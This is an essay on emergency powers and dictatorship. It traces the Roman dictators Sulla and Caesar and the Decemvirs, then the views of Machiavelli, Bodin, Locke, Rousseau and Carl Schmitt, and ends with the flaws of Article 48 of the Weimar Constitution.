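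The sources disagree about parts of Caesar's later dictatorships. Cassius Dio seems to put the third at the start of 46, while Broughton prefers April, after Caesar's victory in Africa. Mommsen thought the second had no fixed end, because Caesar's title on coins from 46 is still dictator for the second time. Broughton answers that the title is missing from other coins, so there was probably a gap between the second and third. Devereaux's guess that Caesar renewed the office every six months from 49 does not fit the ancient accounts, in which his terms were eleven days, then a year, then ten years.

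Vervaet sees Caesar's dictatorship as a sharper break than Sulla's. Sulla had no end date, but he was appointed for a task and was obliged to resign when it was done. Caesar turned the dictatorship into a yearly office that no longer depended on a task. Each term had an expiry date, but the people who could renew it were in no position to refuse him. According to Cassius Dio, the senate had decreed by 45 BC that only Caesar should have soldiers or control public money.

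The final grant made Caesar *dictator perpetuo*. Most writers translate this as "dictator for life", and Plutarch calls it an open tyranny because Caesar's power, already unaccountable, was now permanent too. Wilson notes that *perpetuus* can also mean "uninterrupted", so Caesar may have meant to keep the office for as long as he saw fit and perhaps pass his power to an heir. In practice that would resemble Sulla's open-ended term, except that Sulla's mandate implied he would leave, while Caesar's title implied he would not. Conspirators killed Caesar within seven weeks of the grant. Devereaux thinks many of his supporters in the senate had been hoping he would resign as Sulla had, and that the new title drove the conspirators to act.

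### Abolishing the title

Soon after Caesar died, the consul Antony passed a law that abolished the dictatorship and set the death penalty for anyone who proposed a dictator. Burden-Strevens quotes Dio's objection that the Romans were blaming a title for deeds that came from "armed forces" and "the character of the individual".

Events soon proved Dio right. In 43 BC Antony, who had banned the title of dictator, joined Lepidus and Caesar's heir, the future emperor Augustus, in a three-man board with power to "set the republic in order". Sulla had held the same mandate, which was the most dangerous power of the dictatorship. Like him, the three men published lists of people to kill.

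In 22 BC, during a famine and an epidemic, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down. They brought Augustus a dictator's twenty-four bundles of rods and begged him to accept the office. He agreed to manage the grain supply but refused the dictatorship, tearing his clothes when he could not talk the crowd out of it. Dio thought he was right to refuse, since he already had more power than any dictator and the title would only have made people hate him.

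### Mandate, term or army

The loss of the fixed term is probably the weakest explanation for the collapse, though it is the easiest. Sulla had no fixed term but resigned anyway, and earlier dictators had probably not needed a date to make them leave either. Caesar had fixed terms for most of his time as dictator and kept receiving more.

The new mandate matters more, because it let Sulla weaken the tribunes, who might otherwise have told him that he had gone too far, and it had no end point that others could check. This explains why the office was so dangerous once he held it, but not how he got it. Caesar may never have needed such a mandate. Devereaux thinks Caesar used Sulla's formula by the end, but Broughton believes that at least Caesar's second and third dictatorships had the ordinary war mandate, "for the business to be done".

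Sulla and Caesar both came to power through armies loyal to their commanders. Sulla marched on Rome as a consul and later as a proconsul, Caesar as a proconsul, and each became dictator only after his army controlled the city. Devereaux attributes this loyalty more to long commands than to professional soldiering, since many soldiers of Sulla's time were still property owners serving under the traditional draft. After years under one general, soldiers also had reason to fear that their service would be seen as a crime if he lost. Sulla made the problem worse by keeping the consuls in Italy, which left the senate more dependent on special commands abroad.

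Devereaux concludes that what mattered was "the guardrails, not the office", by which he means short commands, a large supply of capable aristocrats, and leaders willing to compromise with each other. Once these had gone, any office could become dangerous. The years after Caesar support him, because ambitious men took power without the title. But he may underrate what the office did for Sulla and Caesar. It turned a general's orders into laws that officials and courts would apply, and, as Devereaux himself says, Sulla could not undo the precedent he had set.

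Sulla is hard to place in theories that sort dictators by whether they restore an order or found one. He presented his programme as a return to the old republic, but he founded a new order, since the old republic had never barred tribunes from higher office. Wilson thinks Sulla served only one part of the citizens. Yet Sulla resigned even though he had a loyal army, an unlimited mandate and no fixed term.

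Sulla's resignation ended his own power but left in place the political order he had created, along with the senators he had chosen and the veterans he had settled on confiscated land. The historian Sallust has the consul Lepidus tell the people in 78 that Sulla was still tyrannising Rome, though by then Sulla was a private citizen who spent his days hunting and fishing near Cumae. Vervaet explains that Lepidus believed the tyranny would last as long as Sulla's laws did.

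## Machiavelli, Bodin, Locke and Rousseau on emergency rule

Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine official, disagreed with writers who blamed the dictatorship for the end of the Roman Republic. In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* (1531), he argues that Caesar would have found another title had there been no title of dictator, since "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". He blames long commands instead.

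### Machiavelli's case for a lawful office

Machiavelli argues that republics are slow because no council or magistrate can do much alone and agreement takes time. In an urgent crisis, a republic without an emergency office must either break its own procedures or fall. He thinks breaking them does lasting harm even when it saves the republic, because once people are used to leaders breaking the law for good reasons, later leaders will break it for bad ones and give the same excuse. A republic should therefore create a lawful way of acting fast before it needs one. He admired Venice, where a few citizens could settle urgent matters without consulting anyone else, provided they all agreed.

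Machiavelli considered the Roman office safe because the dictator served for a short time, dealt only with the danger he was appointed to meet, and could not "diminish the state" by taking authority from the senate or the people or by replacing the city's old institutions. Within those limits he could decide alone and punish without appeal. It also helped that the Romans were not yet corrupt, so nobody could collect enough money and followers to seize power. Machiavelli also approved of letting the consuls name the dictator, because they lost the most by his appointment and people mind an injury less when they inflict it on themselves.

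Machiavelli's history is selective. He claims that "no dictator ever did anything but good to the republic", but he can say so only by arguing that Sulla and Caesar took their authority rather than received it. That is a reasonable description of both, but the same argument allows any dictator who did serious harm to be reclassified as a usurper. The seven dictators who changed the structure of government through the assemblies, and the six who stayed well past six months, are a bigger problem for his account. Even if they did no harm, they make it hard to believe that a dictator could not exceed his limits. Van den Berge cites de Wilde's reading that Machiavelli would have accepted new laws that returned the state to its first principles. That would accommodate some of the seven, but Sulla described his own programme in much the same way.

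Machiavelli also says that a republic without a dictator "or similar authorities" will always come to ruin in a grave crisis. This claim is hard to test because he defines "similar" broadly, including even the late Roman Republic's practice of instructing a consul to see that the state came to no harm. His argument about precedent is stronger, since it only requires that people imitate successful lawbreaking.

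### The Decemvirs

In 451 BC the Romans elected the Decemvirs, ten men with power to write laws, and within two years they had become tyrants. This conflicts with the idea that authority freely given by voters is safe. Machiavelli addresses the problem in two further chapters, *Why the creation of the Decemvirate in Rome* and *Of the creation of the Decemvirate in Rome*, both available online from Standard Ebooks.

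The Decemvirs had a one-year term. The Romans suspended the consuls, the tribunes and the right of appeal to the people so that the ten could work impartially and without fear. In the first year they behaved well. They displayed their draft laws on ten tables so that citizens could suggest corrections, and they sent a murder case to the people although they could have judged it themselves. Then their leading member, Appius Claudius, spread word that two more tables would complete the code. The people agreed to appoint Decemvirs for another year, partly to keep the consuls from coming back. The other nobles distrusted Appius and asked him to announce the candidates, thinking he would be ashamed to name himself. He named himself first, followed by nine men he expected to support him.

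The new board increased its lictors from twelve to 120 and began to mistreat the plebs. When the year ended, the two extra tables were ready, but the Decemvirs had not published them and used this as a pretext for staying. They kept power by force, helped by young nobles to whom they had given the property of people they had condemned. A war then forced them to summon the senate, which could have removed them but held back because the senators feared that removing them would also bring back the tribunes. Appius then tried to seize a young woman called Virginia, and her father killed her to keep her from him. In response, the soldiers mutinied and withdrew from the city with the rest of the plebs until the Decemvirs resigned.

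The Decemvirs' task had a visible end, which should have made it a good mandate, but they controlled when it was finished. They could prolong it simply by holding back two tables of the law, whereas a dictator could not easily hide that a besieging army had gone home.

Machiavelli's own explanation is that the Decemvirs had nobody to watch them. A dictator worked alongside a senate, consuls and tribunes whose offices he could not abolish. The Romans had removed the consuls and tribunes who could have checked the Decemvirs, because the plebs wanted to be rid of the consuls and the nobles wanted to be rid of the tribunes. Machiavelli calls unrestricted authority dangerous if it lasts a year or more, yet he accepts the lifelong authority of Spartan kings and Venetian doges because others kept them in check. So he seems to have relied more on surviving institutions than on time limits.

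Machiavelli also stops relying on one of his earlier safeguards. In the chapter on the dictator, he says that an uncorrupted people helps keep the dictator within bounds. But in his discussion of the Decemvirs, he says that absolute authority can corrupt a people "in the briefest possible time", and that whoever holds it soon gains money and friends. Civic virtue therefore protects a republic only if the power was limited to begin with.

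In *Machiavelli Against Sovereignty*, Arum (2024) notes that recent work on emergency powers tends to skip the Decemvirs, although Machiavelli developed his view by comparing them with the dictator. On Arum's reading, Machiavelli modelled their election on the "royal law" by which the Roman people supposedly transferred their power to an emperor, and so showed that a free and fair election can lead to tyranny. This leaves Machiavelli with a weaker claim than he started with, which is that authority from the voters is safe if they do not give too much of it. Voters who hate a rival faction are likely to give too much.

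Modern constitutions follow Machiavelli's plan when they set out emergency powers in advance and keep the legislature and courts working while those powers are in use. Van den Berge traces this approach from Machiavelli to Rossiter and the American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman.

### Bodin on borrowed power

Jean Bodin, a French jurist writing in the 1570s, cared less about how much power a dictator had than about whose power it was. In *The six books of a common-weale*, he defines sovereignty as the highest, absolute and perpetual power in a state. Someone who receives absolute power for a limited time only has it on loan. The people still owned the power that a dictator used, just as a man who lends or pawns his goods still owns them. The dictator had "a simple commission" to fight a war, put down sedition, reform the state or set up new officers, and his power ended when the job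 was done. Bodin mentions dictators who resigned after fifteen days, eight days and one day.

The Greek city of Cnidus chose officials every year whom nobody could ever call to account, even after they left office. Bodin says they were not sovereign, because they had to give the power back when the year was over. He applies the same idea to the duke of Anjou, whose brother, Charles IX of France, gave him what Bodin considered the greatest power any subject had ever held, but only "so long as it shall stand with our good pleasure". Bodin counts even the Decemvirs as commissioners, which puts them in the same class as the dictator, whereas Machiavelli had used them as a contrast. Bodin's commissioner may also reform the state, which Machiavelli's dictator must never do.

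Bodin's idea of lent power is useful because it separates holding great power from having a right to keep it. It also explains why the holder must answer to the lender. Schmitt later based his concept of commissarial dictatorship on this idea. A modern legislature lends power in Bodin's sense when it delegates sweeping powers through a statute it can repeal.

A commissioner may keep his borrowed power after his term ends. If he does so with the consent of those who lent it, Bodin says, he is still a borrower. If he does so by force, he is a tyrant, but also a real sovereign, just as an intruder who takes a house by force really does possess it. Bodin does not excuse this, but it means that the distinction between a commissioner and a sovereign holds only while the commissioner respects it. Consent can also be hard to recognise. Bodin accuses Caesar of invading the people's liberty, although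 Caesar had a formal grant for each extension of his power.

If the people only lend a dictator power, as Bodin holds, they also need a way to take it back. Bodin notes that when someone appealed against a dictator's judgment, the tribunes could assemble the people to hear the case. Under the Decemvirs, there were no tribunes or consuls in office. By Bodin's account the Roman people still owned the power, but nobody could convene them to reclaim it, and they got it back by mutiny. Bodin's theory therefore depends on other magistrates staying in office during the emergency, as Machiavelli insisted they should.

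### Locke on prerogative

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke gives emergency power to the executive rather than to a special office. He argues that because lawmakers cannot foresee everything and a large assembly is slow, the executive must have "prerogative", a power to do what it judges best for the public when no law covers the case, and sometimes when the law forbids it. He gives the example of a man who pulls down his innocent neighbour's house to stop a fire from spreading. The man has broken the law, but he may deserve a reward for it.

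Locke's prerogative needs no appointment and has no term, because the ruler always holds it. It is limited only by its purpose, the good of the people. Locke argues that nobody would agree to be ruled for their own harm, so no ruler can have a right to harm them. He describes the use of prerogative where the law is silent as a stopgap until the legislature can conveniently meet. The people may also narrow prerogative by passing laws, and this takes nothing from the king that belonged to him, since he held the power in trust.

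Like Machiavelli, Locke worried about precedent. He repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors claim the same freedom. Machiavelli concluded that a republic should never have to break its laws, but Locke thought some lawbreaking was unavoidable and relied on the people to object when a ruler misused it. He thought the English had usually let their best kings do as they liked and resisted the others.

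Locke also asks who decides whether a ruler has used prerogative well. Between the people's representatives and a king who controls when they meet, he says, there is "no judge on earth". The people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resistance. Locke does not expect this to cause constant disorder, because people put up with a great deal and resist only when the majority feels the harm and is tired of it.

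This safeguard is weak because it has no procedure, deadline or agreed standard of proof, and it will not help a small group whose detention the majority doesn't mind. The example of the fire also makes the theory look stronger than it is. The neighbours saw the flames and can see whether they stopped, whereas citizens who hear that the government has foiled a secret plot mostly have to take its word for it. Short of rebellion, they could ask for a new law, but in Locke's England the king decided when Parliament met. Prerogative also has no expiry date at which a ruler must justify keeping it.

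Locke's view is attractive because the ruler cannot point to a special statute or a grant of office and must defend what he did by its results. According to *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism*, several legal theorists explored a revised version of prerogative after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Oren Gross's proposal that officials may sometimes act outside the law is close to it.

### Rousseau on silencing the laws

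Jean-Jacques Rousseau returned to the Roman office of dictator in a short chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), online as Standard Ebooks' *The Dictatorship*. Geuna (2017), in *Extraordinary Accidents in the Life of Republics*, counts him among the writers who reworked Machiavelli's ideas on dictatorship. Like Locke, Rousseau thought that no lawmaker could foresee everything, but he allowed the suspension of laws only when the country's survival was at stake.

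Rousseau wanted emergency powers to fit the danger. If the government only has to act faster, the state can concentrate power in one or two of its members and leave the laws in force, as the Roman senate did when it charged the consuls with the safety of the Republic. If the laws themselves stand in the way, the state can name a supreme ruler who suspends them all for a time. Rousseau wrote that this ruler "can do anything, except make laws."

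Rousseau's dictator can suspend laws but not make them. For Rousseau, a law expresses the general will, the will of the citizens as a body, and nobody else can express it for them. When the state may perish, the citizens undoubtedly want it to survive, so a dictator can suspend the laws on that basis. But he cannot infer from this what permanent laws they would choose. This gives a principled reason for barring emergency rulers from changing laws. Modern constitutions that forbid amendments during an emergency apply a narrower version of the same rule.

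Rousseau could partly explain away the seven Roman dictators who changed the government, because the voters passed the laws that made those changes. But that explanation is harder to square with his claim that a dictator suspends the legislative authority, since those dictators evidently left it working. A larger problem is that a dictator can do permanent damage without making any law, for example by having opposition leaders killed while the laws are suspended.

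Rousseau's favourite example was the conspiracy against the Republic led by the nobleman Catiline in 63 BC. The senate gave the consuls emergency authority, and one of them, Cicero, had citizens executed illegally. The Romans celebrated him, then punished him and later recalled him. Rousseau thought they should have appointed a dictator, who could have done the same things lawfully. He saw little danger in this because a dictator in the city was weak, and the real threat came from armies like those of Sulla and Caesar. He may be right about the danger to the Republic, but a dictator would never have had to answer for the executions, whereas Cicero did. Locke would probably have counted Cicero's accountability in favour of leaving such acts outside the law.

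Rousseau sets the strictest time limit of the four. The dictator's term must be very short and must never be extended. He says that in a crisis that calls for a dictator, the state is soon either lost or saved, and after that the dictatorship is "either tyrannical or idle". He believes that six months gave Roman dictators time to deal with the emergency but none to think of further projects. With a longer term, they might have tried to stay on, as the Decemvirs did.

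A coup or a siege may fit this description, but some emergencies last for years. Hannibal's army was in Italy from 218 to 203 BC. Van den Berge counts at least twelve dictatorships in those years, but many of the dictators only held elections, and the Romans left most of the fighting to their ordinary commanders. This suggests a good defence of Rousseau's rule, which is that when a danger lasts for years, the legislature has time to debate it and pass new laws for the government to act under, so the government doesn't have to act without law.

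The defence of an absolute ban on extension fails if the legislature still cannot meet when the term runs out, perhaps because the enemy holds the capital. The republic would then face Machiavelli's choice between breaking its rules and perishing. Many modern constitutions avoid this by allowing an extension through a special procedure. The Decemvirs got their second year that way, with the people's consent, because Appius said two tables of laws were left to write.

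## Schmitt's two kinds of dictatorship

Bodin thought that the people granted a dictator his power and could revoke it. In his book *Dictatorship* (1921), which he later summarised in the 1926 article, Schmitt started from this idea and asked what happens when the people grant the power outside any constitution, so that nobody has a lawful way to revoke it. He concluded that there are two kinds of dictatorship, commissarial and sovereign, and that Europe moved from the first to the second in the French Revolution.

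### A jurist who had administered martial law

Schmitt (1888–1985) had first-hand experience of emergency rule. From March 1915 he served in Munich on the military staff that ran martial law in Bavaria, and in 1916 he published an essay on dictatorship and the state of siege. In April 1919 revolutionaries proclaimed a soviet republic in Munich. Government forces and volunteer troops retook the city in May, and the volunteers executed hundreds of communists without a proper trial. According to the translators' introduction to his book, Schmitt's office was at the centre of the army's resistance, and he did not leave military service until July. The Weimar Constitution came into effect the next month, and he began writing the book.

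Schmitt did not support the Nazis before Hitler took power, but he joined them soon afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people came to see him as the regime's "Crown Jurist". He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and worked to rid German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Academic rivals brought him down in 1936. After the war he never held a university post again and never expressed regret.

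Biographers disagree about whether he acted from ambition or conviction. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues in his introduction to *Law as Politics* (1998), a collection of essays on Schmitt, that Schmitt's theory committed him to welcoming Hitler. That charge is about Schmitt's later Weimar writings more than his 1921 book, which many of Schmitt's critics still find useful.

### Delegates of the senate and of the king

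For Schmitt, a dictator has a concrete task and may use whatever means it requires. His measures are judged by whether they work, not by whether they are lawful. This freedom depends on the task having an end, and Schmitt called a dictatorship without "the purpose of making itself superfluous" mere despotism. He compared dictatorship to self-defence, where what the defender must do depends on an actual attacker. Improving the general welfare sets no such limit, so he refused to call the well-meaning absolutist governments of the eighteenth century dictatorships. A mandate to "reform the state" doesn't set one either.

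Schmitt's model of the commissarial type is the Roman dictator. Officials of the existing order gave the dictator a task, and that order was still in place when he finished. Schmitt complained that later writers had forgotten this. They called Napoleon, Bismarck and even Pope Pius IX dictators, meaning little more than that each was a strong man at the head of a centralised organisation.

Absolute monarchs also used delegates, such as a commissar sent to a troubled province with power to override the local authorities. The commissar was a dictator in Schmitt's sense, but he acted for the king, who remained sovereign. The king himself was not a dictator, because nobody had commissioned him and his subjects expected him to govern by law in normal times.

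After dissolving a parliament in January 1655, Oliver Cromwell governed England for a time through eleven major-generals, who collected extra taxes from royalists, disarmed opponents and arrested suspects. Schmitt classes the major-generals as commissarial dictators. Cromwell had been one himself while he commanded the army on behalf of the Long Parliament, but he dissolved that parliament in 1653 and from then on answered to nobody. Even with that much power, Schmitt does not count him as a sovereign dictator, because Cromwell said that his power came from God, and a sovereign dictator has to claim that it comes from the people.

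### Sieyès and the power to make a constitution

Sieyès's idea of constituent power provided a theory for the claim to act for the people. In his 1789 pamphlet on the third estate, the commoners of France, he argued that only the nation can make a constitution, because no official or assembly can have made the rules that created it. In his view, the nation may therefore replace its government at any time and in any way, and it has no duties to its officials, although they have duties to it.

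A nation of millions cannot draft a constitution itself, though. Sieyès thought that most people in a modern economy were too busy producing and consuming to devote themselves to politics. He thought they should elect representatives, who would work out what the nation wanted instead of following voters' instructions. Representatives elected specifically to make a constitution would have a freedom that ordinary legislators lack.

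Schmitt noticed that the representatives formally depend completely on the people, who may dismiss them at any time. But nobody can hold them to anything in substance, because the people's will has no definite content until the representatives give it some. Schmitt even thought that this will *had* to be unclear, because once it took a fixed shape, it would be one more rule under a constitution and no longer the power that makes constitutions.

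The idea of constituent power can easily be used to justify dictatorship. If a civil war or the existing government prevents the people from exercising that power, somebody must remove the obstacle, and whoever does so can claim to be working for the people even though the people have not yet been able to speak. If the existing government can count as an obstacle, any group of revolutionaries can make this argument at any time, including those who want to overthrow the last group.

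### The Convention shelves its own constitution

The National Convention met on 20 September 1792 to write a constitution for France, whose king had been suspended from power the month before.

The National Convention completed the constitution on 24 June 1793, and the voters approved it. In Schmitt's view, the Convention's mandate had then ended. But foreign armies were invading and parts of the country were in revolt, and on 10 October the Convention declared that the government would be "revolutionary" until there was peace. The constitution never took effect.

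Schmitt classed this as a sovereign dictatorship, although it looks commissarial because the Convention was suspending a constitution that it meant to protect. His reason was that nobody had the legal authority to suspend the constitution, under either the Convention's mandate or the new constitution itself. The Convention could only bypass all existing law and appeal to the people's constituent power, saying that war and counter-revolution were keeping the people from using it. By contrast, Abraham Lincoln, whom Schmitt cites for the idea of suspending a constitution in order to save it, was president under a constitution already in force.

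The Convention ruled the provinces through its own members. On 9 March 1793 it sent eighty-two of them to recruit 300,000 men, and at times as many as half its members were away on missions. They could dismiss officials, arrest suspects and take any other measures they thought necessary. Schmitt describes their rule as a commissarial dictatorship inside a sovereign one, because the Convention had sent them and could recall them. Even the Committee of Public Safety, which dominated the government by 1794, was legally just a committee of the Convention. The Convention overthrew the Committee's leading member, Robespierre, in July 1794.

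Marc de Wilde (2020), in *Roman dictatorship in the French Revolution*, objects that the Jacobins, the radicals who led the Convention in these months, never spoke of a "sovereign dictatorship" and rejected dictatorship of every kind. As early as 1790, critics accused the general Lafayette of wanting to be dictator. They meant a dictator as Montesquieu had described him, a magistrate who protected the Roman aristocracy against the people. Such an office had no place in a state based on popular sovereignty. Only the journalist Marat openly asked for a dictator, to punish "bad citizens". His proposal embarrassed his allies because it let their rivals accuse them of plotting against the Convention.

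De Wilde is right about the word, and he explains better than Schmitt does why "dictator" became an insult. But his account weakens Schmitt's classification less. Schmitt knew that the revolutionaries officially avoided the word. He also found a speech from April 1793 in which Bertrand Barère, a leading member of the Convention, said that the Convention did exercise a dictatorship, and that it was legitimate because the people were exercising it over themselves. The Convention's actions in October fit Schmitt's category of sovereign dictatorship, whatever its members called them.

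### The two types defined

A commissarial dictator suspends parts of a constitution to save it, and is given this task by people who hold power under that constitution. A sovereign dictator sets the whole constitution aside to make a new one possible, and claims to act for the people as the holders of constituent power.

"Sovereign" is a confusing name for the second type, because the dictator is officially still a delegate of the people, who are the sovereign. He rules in their name while also giving them orders.

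Both commissarial and sovereign dictators present their rule as temporary, although accounts of the distinction often describe the sovereign dictator as permanent. A ruler's promise to leave therefore does not show which type he is. Schmitt placed sovereign dictatorship in the gap between the fall of one constitutional order and the start of the next, and it is supposed to end when the new constitution takes effect. The communists of his day likewise described the dictatorship of the proletariat as a transition to a society with no state. In a passage that the political theorist John McCormick quotes, Schmitt pointed out that they felt entitled to overthrow the existing state because the time was ripe, and kept their own dictatorship "because the time is not yet ripe".

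Five questions separate the types better:

1. Who gave the ruler authority? A commissarial dictator receives it from people who hold office under the existing constitution. A sovereign dictator claims to have it directly from the people.
2. What happens to the existing constitution? The first suspends parts of it, and the second sets all of it aside.
3. Can the ruler make law that lasts? A commissarial dictator can only take measures that lapse with the emergency. For a sovereign dictator, lasting law is the whole purpose.
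4. What event ends the rule? In one case the danger passes, and in the other a new constitution takes effect.
5. Who judges whether that event has happened? Under a commissarial dictatorship it can be the body that made the appointment, since that body still exists. Under a sovereign one there is usually nobody but the dictator.

### Cincinnatus, Sulla and the Convention

The table gives the answers for three cases, taking Livy's story of Cincinnatus at face value.

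| | Cincinnatus, 458 BC | Sulla | The Convention, from October 1793 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The usual nomination | A law that voters passed while his army held the city | Its own claim to act for the people |
| Existing constitution | Stayed in force | Kept its offices, but with large changes | Shelved before it took effect |
| Lasting law | None | Yes, by decree | Yes |
| Ending event | Defeat of the Aequi | A republic "in order" | Peace, followed by constitutional government |
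| Judge of that event | Cincinnatus | Sulla | The Convention |

Cincinnatus is clearly commissarial on the first four questions. He does no better than the other two on the fifth, because a Roman dictator decided for himself when his task was finished. The answer to the fourth question protected the Romans, because everybody in the city could learn that the Aequi had gone.

Sulla fits neither type well. Schmitt thought the contrast between the old dictators and men like Sulla and Caesar already pointed towards his distinction, and Sulla does look like a sovereign dictator when judged by whether he made lasting law and what event ended his power. But he had a formal grant of power, however irregular, and he claimed to be restoring the old constitution, never that the people were making a new one through him. The theory of constituent power, on which sovereign dictatorship depends, appeared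 almost nineteen centuries later. Sulla is best described as a ruler with a commissarial title who did much of what a sovereign dictator does. Such a ruler may be harder to oppose, since he can answer every complaint by pointing to the law that appointed him.

The Convention fits sovereign dictatorship on all five questions, with one complication. It promised to rule until there was peace, which outsiders can recognise, and in this respect its mandate was better than Sulla's. However, France was still at war in 1795, when the Convention gave way to a new government under a different constitution from the one voters had approved.

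Schmitt would decide the type mainly by the first question. The last two are more useful for judging whether power will be given back, because they show whether anyone else could tell when it should be and had the authority to say so.

### The sovereign in *Political Theology*

*Political Theology* (Schmitt, 1922), published a year later, opens with his most famous sentence, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he meant a danger so extreme that somebody must have unlimited authority and be able to suspend the entire legal order. Not every emergency decree or police measure counts as an exception in this sense.

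Schmitt starts from the idea that officials can apply legal rules only when life is more or less normal. "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos", he wrote. A rule about how to serve a court summons, for example, is useless in a city where nobody can safely cross the street. Somebody therefore has to decide whether conditions are normal enough for the law to work, and no rule can settle this, because the question is whether the rules apply. For Schmitt, whoever decides is the sovereign, even if the constitution mentions no such person.

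Schmitt accepted that time limits, lists of permitted powers and mutual control between institutions could make the question of sovereignty less important, but he did not think they could eliminate it.

### Did Schmitt merge the two types?

McCormick argues that by 1922 Schmitt had abandoned the best idea in his 1921 book. In Rome, one set of people decided that there was an emergency, and another man dealt with it. *Political Theology* gives both decisions to one person, who settles whether there is an emergency "as well as what must be done to eliminate it". It also drops the time limit, the specific task, and the duty to restore the old order. In 1921, that duty had justified the dictator's freedom of action.

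McCormick also sees a change of tone between the two books. *Dictatorship* treats the exception as a danger and the normal legal order as worth restoring. In *Political Theology*, routine has made the normal order stale and the exception revives it, so a constitution might benefit from an emergency.

McCormick offers two explanations. One is the influence of the sociologist Max Weber, who had come to hope that charismatic leaders could rescue politics from bureaucracy. Parts of *Political Theology* were meant for a volume in Weber's honour. The other is fear of communism. The closing pages of *Dictatorship* treat the communists as heirs of the Convention, and McCormick thinks they hint that Germany needed its own sovereign dictatorship to fight them. This second explanation is weaker because, as he admits, the key passage is unclear and Schmitt implies the point without arguing for it. A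 later chapter, *From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy* (2004), describes the same drift as cryptic at the end of *Dictatorship*, more direct in *Political Theology*, and unmistakable over the rest of Schmitt's career in the Weimar Republic.

Other readers see Schmitt as a defender of the republic. George Schwab says in a note to his translation of *Political Theology* that Schmitt regarded the German president's emergency powers as commissarial. The president could suspend the constitution but could not abolish it, which only a sovereign dictator could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Schwab with several scholars, among them Joseph Bendersky, Ellen Kennedy and Benjamin Schupmann, who hold that Schmitt's Weimar writings can be separated from his Nazi ones and contain insight into what a liberal constitution needs to survive. Schmitt warned early that the republic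 was giving full rights to parties that openly wanted to destroy it. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, notes that scholars have traced the idea of "militant democracy", a democracy that restricts its declared enemies, partly to him.

Schmitt saw no break between the two books. In *Political Theology* he cites *Dictatorship* as having shown that seventeenth-century writers already understood sovereignty as the power to decide on the exception. One can also read *Dictatorship* as a book about delegates and *Political Theology* as a book about who authorizes them. On that reading, the later book did not have to repeat the rules for a delegate.

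This defence answers the charge that Schmitt forgot his distinction, but not McCormick's main point. Schmitt explained in 1921 how the Romans separated declaring an emergency from managing it, but the following year he combined the two and described the modern habit of dividing such powers as an attempt to "repress" the question of sovereignty. Even if his warning about the republic's enemies was correct, his remedy could still be unsafe. Vinx, in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, makes a similar criticism of Schmitt's later proposal that the president should guard the constitution, arguing that it left individuals and minorities without adequate protection.

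### Three weak points

Even if no legislature can foresee every crisis, it does not follow that somebody must stand above the law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, legal systems contain rules about what to do and about who decides. A constitution can let the legislature declare an emergency, the cabinet manage it and a court review what the cabinet did. People may have to obey a final decision by any of these bodies even if it is wrong, but none of them is sovereign in Schmitt's sense, because each can decide only its own part.

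Schmitt would answer that such rules also fail in real chaos. They sometimes do. If invaders have captured the legislature and the judges have fled, it hardly matters who had the right to declare an emergency. But most emergencies leave a legislature able to meet. Many democracies also seem to have nobody who could suspend the whole legal order and enforce the suspension, yet they plainly have law. They may be badly prepared for a catastrophe, but that practical weakness does not prove that they have a hidden sovereign.

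Schmitt's idea of normality causes more trouble. Suppose a general strike closes a country's ports. The shipowners say things will be normal when the ships sail, and the strikers say a normal country is one where workers can strike. A ruler who "restores order" by arresting the strike committee has taken a side. Schmitt more or less conceded this when he observed that public order looks different to a military bureaucracy, a city run by merchants and a radical party. In a deeply divided country, the sovereign's decision may therefore force one group's idea of normal life on everyone else.

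The difficulty affects commissarial dictatorship too, because a delegate who claims only to restore the old order may be quietly building a new one. But others can check his actions against a written constitution. If it protects the right to strike, for example, a judge can say that an order without that right is not the old one. Nobody can check a sovereign dictator this way, because the constitution that would set the standard has not been written yet.

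The last weakness applies only to sovereign dictatorship. A sovereign dictator claims to speak for the people, but the old constitution has gone and the new one is not yet in force, so there is no agreed procedure for finding out what the people want. Schmitt later answered, in *The Concept of the Political*, that a people exists before it has any constitution, as a group whose members are ready to fight together against a common enemy. Even if he is right, this does not settle which of two rival juntas speaks for the people when both claim to.

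Herrero argues in *Carl Schmitt on the Transformations of the People in Modernity* that Schmitt's treatment of Sieyès shows all politics since the French Revolution is bound to be "authoritarian populism", whether or not its procedures are democratic. This seems too sweeping, because claims to speak for the people differ in whether they can be challenged. Voters can choose a constituent assembly in a free election, as the Germans did in 1919, and can then vote on the text it produces.

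A vote at the end is a weaker safeguard when the ruler has already destroyed the alternative. Schmitt cites the constitutional historian Charles Borgeaud, who held that the people act as a true sovereign only if they can choose between the old regime and the new one. After a revolution the old regime is usually gone, and voters who are tired of disorder may accept whatever they are offered. Even so, a flawed vote is better evidence of the people's will than a ruler's word. In 1793 the French approved a constitution by vote, but the Convention set it aside and continued to govern in their name.

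## The Weimar failure and Rossiter's eleven criteria

A Roman dictator decided for himself when his task was finished. Germany's Weimar Constitution of 1919 gave that decision to the elected chamber of parliament, the Reichstag, which could cancel any of the president's emergency measures by a simple majority. Germany became a dictatorship within fourteen years, even though this arrangement was safer on paper than the Roman one. With that failure in mind, several political scientists in the 1930s and 1940s drew up rules for emergency power that might prevent a repetition.

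### What Article 48 allowed

Article 48, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution* (1919), gave the president his emergency powers. If a German state failed in its duties, he could use the army to enforce them. If public order and security were seriously disturbed or endangered, he could take "the measures necessary" to restore them, with troops if needed. He could also suspend seven rights, wholly or in part: personal liberty, the protection of the home, the secrecy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and private property.

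The Weimar president had to inform the Reichstag of his emergency measures without delay, and the Reichstag could annul them. Every decree also needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister, who took responsibility for it by signing, and the Reichstag could force the chancellor or any minister to resign.

The president could get around these checks. He appointed and dismissed the chancellor, so he could look for one who would countersign his decrees. He could also dissolve the Reichstag. The election could be up to sixty days away, and the new Reichstag had up to thirty more days to meet, so there could be no Reichstag to revoke a decree for as long as three months. Article 48 also left the details to a statute, which the Reichstag never passed.

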